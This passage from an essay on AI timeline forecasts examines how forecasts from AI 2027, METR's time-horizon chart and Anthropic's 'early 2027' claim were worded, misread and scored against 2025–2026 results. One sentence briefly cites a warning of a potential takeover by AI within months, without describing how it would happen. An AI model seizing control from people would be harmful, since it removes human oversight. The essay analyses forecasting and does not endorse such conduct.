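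In their correction, the authors conceded that comparing a mode with a median was an easy mistake, because they hadn't shown their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They also changed the website to display dates from Kokotajlo's inputs by default. They had stated on the original page that the inputs were Lifland's, but visitors looking for Kokotajlo's forecast could easily miss that.

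The website's dates also came from a single model run with every input set to its median. With Lifland's inputs, that run reached superintelligence in July 2034. Yet in January, his median for TED-AI, a less advanced stage, was January 2035, which he described as a year and a half earlier than the model's output. The model's median for TED-AI must therefore have been around mid-2036, about two years after the single run reached superintelligence. Visitors who took the displayed dates for medians would have been seriously misled, no matter whose inputs were used.

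To promote *AI 2027*, its authors had earlier posted a chart of AI time horizons rising to a superhuman coder in March 2027. After titotal criticised it, Lifland conceded that the curve did not closely represent the model's typical path, even among the runs that reached a superhuman coder in that month, and he apologised. He also agreed that the label "exponential" needed clarifying, because horizons in the runs with that label also grew faster than exponentially once AI began to speed up research.

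Lifland admitted that the timelines forecast had no prominent warning that it rested on judgement as well as measured trends. He hesitated to add one because he feared that people outside his community would dismiss the whole forecast, though he suspected himself of motivated reasoning. His fear was understandable, but readers who learn from a critic that the inputs were partly guesswork will probably trust the forecast less than if they had known from the start.

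One reader suggested renaming the scenario something like "If AI was 2027" to reflect its authors' current views. Kokotajlo thought this was a very inefficient way to repeat what they had been saying all along, and preferred to publish more scenarios with other dates.

The group's November 2026 headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", has some of the faults that the group had found in the press. It leaves out the assumption, in the forecast by Lifland and colleagues below it, that nobody deliberately slows development. The words "after all" also suggest that the group had once predicted 2027, dropped that prediction and returned to it, which is close to the story the group had corrected in January.

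### What people read into METR's graph

METR's chart of time horizons looks easy to read, with one rising line and a scale in minutes and hours. By February 2026 it was well known enough for MIT Technology Review to run an article about it. The month before, Thomas Kwa had published a list of corrections for METR because he often saw people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support.

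A model with a five-hour horizon has a 50% success rate on tasks that take people five hours. The most common misreading may be that the model can work alone for five hours. The figure also doesn't mean that people can hand over every task shorter than five hours. Suppose someone gives the model jobs that would each take them five hours, spends an hour checking each result, and redoes the half that fail. On average they spend 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 hours per job, which saves 30% of their time. If they can't check the results, they can't rely on saving any time. Some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

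METR can't measure the horizon at 99% success. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately either, but takes it from a curve with two adjustable numbers fitted to all of a model's results, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

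People also use the chart to rank models. The error bars have typically covered a factor of about two in each direction, and Kwa sees little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Other reasonable ways of timing the human workers could shift the figures by more than that. For example, using the ordinary average of their times would raise the figures by about 25%.

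Others read the vertical axis as a measure of work in general, but it covers mostly software and research tasks. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. A task's length doesn't always predict its difficulty, even within software. OpenAI tested models on a set of paid freelance jobs and found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, and a model's success rate.

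Forecasters face a related problem when they extend the trend line. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. He thinks the question has no right answer because METR's tasks involve no interaction with people.

Kwa still stands by the slope of the long-run trend, but a headline about a new model usually reports its horizon instead.

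### Anthropic's "early 2027"

AI companies often give a date without any probability. In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy its recommendations for an AI action plan, and summarised them in a blog post. The post gave a date for "powerful AI", by which Anthropic means, among other things, AI that equals or surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by an AI safety research group in autumn 2025, tries to establish what Anthropic had actually predicted. A footnote compares three versions:

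| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | It "could come as early as 2026", but could also take much longer |
| The submission to the White House office | It "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| The blog post about the submission | "We expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 |

Anthropic's blog post attributes its forecast to Amodei's essay, but it changes the essay's "could" to "expect" and omits the warning that transformative AI might take much longer to arrive. The company itself, rather than journalists, overstated its chief executive's forecast.

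Redwood Research read "we expect" as a probability above 50% and the weaker phrases as perhaps 25%, and settled on about 50% for the sake of argument. The submission also stated that powerful AI will be built before the administration's term ends in January 2029. Redwood took that to mean about 80% by then, which would still be consistent with only 25% by early 2027. Redwood's own estimate for early 2027 was 6%. (That figure predates everything that happened in 2026, so nobody should quote it as Redwood's current view.)

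The missing probability matters when people judge the prediction. Suppose powerful AI doesn't arrive by early 2027, an outcome to which Redwood gave 94%. If Anthropic meant a 25% chance of arrival, it gave that outcome 75%, and the miss favours Redwood's view by a factor of only 1.25. If Anthropic meant 50%, the factor is 1.9, and if it meant 80%, the factor is 4.7. Because Anthropic's wording gives no number, it allows a critic to treat the miss as a disgrace and a defender to treat it as bad luck.

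"Early 2027" could mean the first third of the year or the first half. Redwood chose the start of July 2027 as a generous deadline and proposed several tests of the forecast. The clearest is whether AI can do all or virtually all of the work of AI research, which employees of AI companies should be able to judge. Redwood also asked Anthropic for predictions about earlier dates, so that people could check before mid-2027 whether the forecast was on course.

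A precise prediction can mislead too, if readers misunderstand what the number measures. In 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood believed this hadn't happened, but also thought it was a poor measure. Anthropic's staff reported working only 20% to 40% faster when AI was probably already writing most of the code they kept. Anyone who took "90% of code" to mean that programmers would get ten times as much done would have been wrong even if the prediction had come true.

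OpenAI calls its date for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, an internal goal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, added that the company may "totally fail" to meet it, the Irish Examiner reported. Companies set goals partly to motivate people, so a goal can be useful even if they expect to miss it. Redwood couldn't tell how far OpenAI meant the date as a prediction, so anyone who includes it in a list of forecasts should explain that it's an internal goal.

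### What a short summary has to include

A faithful summary states who made the forecast and when, what event it concerns, which statistic it gives, how wide the spread is and what conditions apply. All of this fits into one sentence:

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He gave a 10% chance that this would happen by January 2027, a 50% chance by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

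That is too long for a headline but fits in an opening paragraph. The summary should also say whether the numbers are the forecaster's own or a model's. These are Kokotajlo's own. Lifland's and Halstead's medians for the same event were more than a year later, so "the AI Futures Project predicts" would be wrong.

If a summary has to leave something out, the event being forecast should be the last thing to cut. The forecasts in Mowshowitz's November 2026 review of people's new timelines, which includes the heading "Time Until What?", show why. The AI Futures Project expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano warned of a potential takeover by AI within six to twelve months. A list of the dates alone would suggest that the three disagree about when one event will happen, although each forecast was about a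 different event.

A report that a forecast has changed needs even more care, because it contains two forecasts. Both should come from the same person, concern the same event and be given as the same statistic. By that standard, the January 2026 story would have been that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

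## How the forecasts compare with what happened

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, because it hasn't arrived, and a year without it is only weak evidence for one forecast over another. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. If that doesn't happen, another forecaster who said 1% will have given the actual outcome only 1.1 times the probability Cotra did (0.99/0.90).

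People can score only forecasters' interim predictions, about benchmark results, revenue or computing. Scoring them can show that an input was wrong, such as Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, but it can't test the step from the inputs to the date. Suppose two forecasters expect the same benchmark results next year, but one thinks an AI with those results is nearly ready to do research and the other thinks decades of work remain. Next year's results will match both forecasts equally well.

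### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI scored the forecasts for 2025 that 421 people made in a survey by the AI Digest. Cotra came third. Most respondents found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, but 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected human-level machines by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

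| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
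| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly accurate. The least accurate was the one for Cybench, partly because some forecasters thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it.

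The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold. Forecasters were also too confident about revenue, since only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the result, compared with about 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-bench.

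*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis of an earlier contest with prize money, found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but slightly overestimated economic indicators. Forecasters are therefore not always too cautious about economic measures.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but they weren't more accurate. Their accuracy scores averaged −0.014, against +0.059 for the later group, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A gap that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The 2025 benchmark results therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's dates.

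### Forecasts for 2026

AI progressed faster in 2026 than most forecasters expected. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, finds that the general public and superforecasters (the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. He finds that AI researchers underestimated it by less, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

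Todd made some of his own forecasts as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters, which he joined in August 2025.

| Measure, end of 2026 | Other forecasters | Todd | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mostly lower than Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 14% (experts) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
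| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for all leading AI companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

The institute's own reports support Todd on the direction of the errors. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The experts forecast 3.4 hours by December, which matches METR's long-run trend of doubling every seven months. METR reported 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd made a similar mistake in early 2025, when he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024.

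In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected a score of 33% on the programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025. The result is less dramatic than it looks because the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. Earlier models had already solved three between them, and GPT-5.2 added two.

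In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters, and by September 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters had on average given a 9.7% chance to the results AI went on to achieve on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts had given 24.6%. For an AI gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%. The same forecasters were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they didn't underestimate every technology. Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend.

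The largest error in Todd's comparison was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. In September 2026, AI appeared to have solved one, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

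Todd chose which forecasts to include, and some of his own early ones were informal descriptions of a trend. He had also argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, so fast progress supports his own argument. A different selection gives company leaders a much worse record. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions, and by September only one of the five it had judged had come true. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

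The two records are partly compatible because they treat late predictions differently. Todd suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months, while the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. But widely publicised predictions are probably more extreme than most, and five predictions are too few to rank anyone.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra raised her forecast for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 from 24 hours to over 100. By November the horizon was about 40 hours, the top of her January range (her 80th percentile). METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is rough, but her first forecast may turn out closer than her second. In the 2025 survey, the median FrontierMath forecast made before the sudden jump by OpenAI's o3 model was about 30% too low, and the median forecast made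 afterwards was about 10% too high.

### How *AI 2027* has done

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the many dated predictions in the scenario *AI 2027* with what happened. It estimates a pace for each measure, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. In the scenario, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so its pace was about a third. This ratio is unstable over such short periods. The same four-month delay would hardly change it for an event predicted two years after publication.

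OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench was much slower than predicted. The best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the scenario's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that was published by mistake.

The AI Futures Project got its overall figure of 65% by first averaging within categories such as compute and revenue. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. The project preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which is less informative than direct signs of what AI can do. That is a reasonable argument, and choosing the lower figure reduced the project's own grade.

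The choice affects the dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this transition would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. By the same arithmetic, the transition would start around May 2027 at 84% and around April 2028 at 58%, the lowest of their averages.

In August 2026 they raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. They had new data, but they had also changed the list of predictions, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the new data. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly been on schedule.

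The scenario's clearest failure was its prediction that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and make computing a high priority. The authors saw no sign that this had happened. The scenario also assumed that the leading American companies had better computer security than they did. Its biggest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had barely risen in the survey the authors used. They wondered whether they should have picked a different measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but authors who grade their own forecasts are more likely to question a measure when it shows they were wrong.

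AI's speed-up of research has moved the most relative to the scenario. In February it was far behind schedule, mainly because the scenario had started from too high an estimate. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it made that estimate before METR published its experiment in which AI slowed programmers down. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings at Anthropic that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

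That conclusion depends heavily on METR's central estimate, a 1.7-fold speed-up of all AI progress. If software accounts for half of that progress, software research is going 2.4 times as fast, compared with 1.9 times by the end of 2026 in the scenario. At the bottom of METR's range, a 1.2-fold speed-up, software research would be going only 1.4 times as fast, still slower than in the scenario.

Grading the forecasts against outcomes would be more convincing if an outsider did it, using measures fixed in advance. The independent testing that Sarma and colleagues call for would include such comparisons.

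### Benchmarks as evidence for a date

The 2026 results are evidence against late forecasts that assumed benchmark scores would rise slowly, but much weaker evidence against those based on doubts that benchmarks measure the right thing. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects AGI to take several decades. A crucial difference between him and Lifland is how much weight they give to benchmark progress.

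RE-Bench shows why people can disagree about how well the forecasts match what happened. By the end of 2025 the best AI had scored 1.13 on five of its seven tasks, compared with 1 for human experts, yet people still did most AI research. The benchmarks and gaps model behind *AI 2027* added time to its forecast for the differences between these tasks and real work. The high scores confirm the model's starting point but do not test the added time, which was based mostly on judgement.

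The evidence for a recent acceleration is similarly limited, because the three measures on which Epoch AI found faster progress mainly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer and companies can train models directly on the result. Epoch found no acceleration on a fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at a problem and no outside tools, though it had little data from before the speed-up. Leading benchmarks also often stop being useful within two years, as Sarma and colleagues note, and their questions can leak into training data.

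The 2022 tournament is the closest thing to a direct test of whether good short-term forecasters deserve more trust about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The long-term forecasts were about risks, not arrival dates, and many of the settled questions had nothing to do with AI. Still, the result gives no support for choosing a timeline because its author predicted last year's benchmarks well.

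Revenue is probably better evidence than a test score, because customers pay for work they find useful. AI revenue has grown faster than even forecasters with short timelines expected. In *AI 2027*, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. This growth makes it harder to argue that AI only performs well in tests, but a company can sell a lot of coding help before its AI can run a research project.

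The panel's long-range forecasts still put AGI decades away. In spring 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, a median date of 2050. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen by 2100 moves the overall 50% date to about 2057. The Forecasting Research Institute will settle the question by the panel's own opinion, so people might dispute the forecasts' scores even if AGI arrives.

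### The pace of human and organisational change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and hospitals found a faster way to run them. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which puts the largest economic and social effects decades away because new methods, useful products and widespread adoption each take time.

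*How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter, describes a 2026 survey of economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public by Ezra Karger and colleagues. Only people from the AI industry expected economic growth above 4% a year if AI progressed rapidly. Cotra's threshold for transformative AI amounts to growth of about 32% a year. Todd also expected AI to have little effect on output and employment by now, and he was right.

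This view is a strong objection to early dates for transformative AI, which by definition must change the world, but a weaker one to early dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher, because an AI company can use a new model in its own laboratory without waiting for hospitals or regulators. Forecasters such as Kokotajlo expect research inside these companies to speed up first, and the resulting AI to overcome many of the obstacles outside the companies.

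The two sides therefore disagree most directly about whether AI can do research. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't contradict this, since AI can make human researchers much faster without being able to replace them. A Superhuman AI Researcher, however, has to be able to replace them. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly with newer models.
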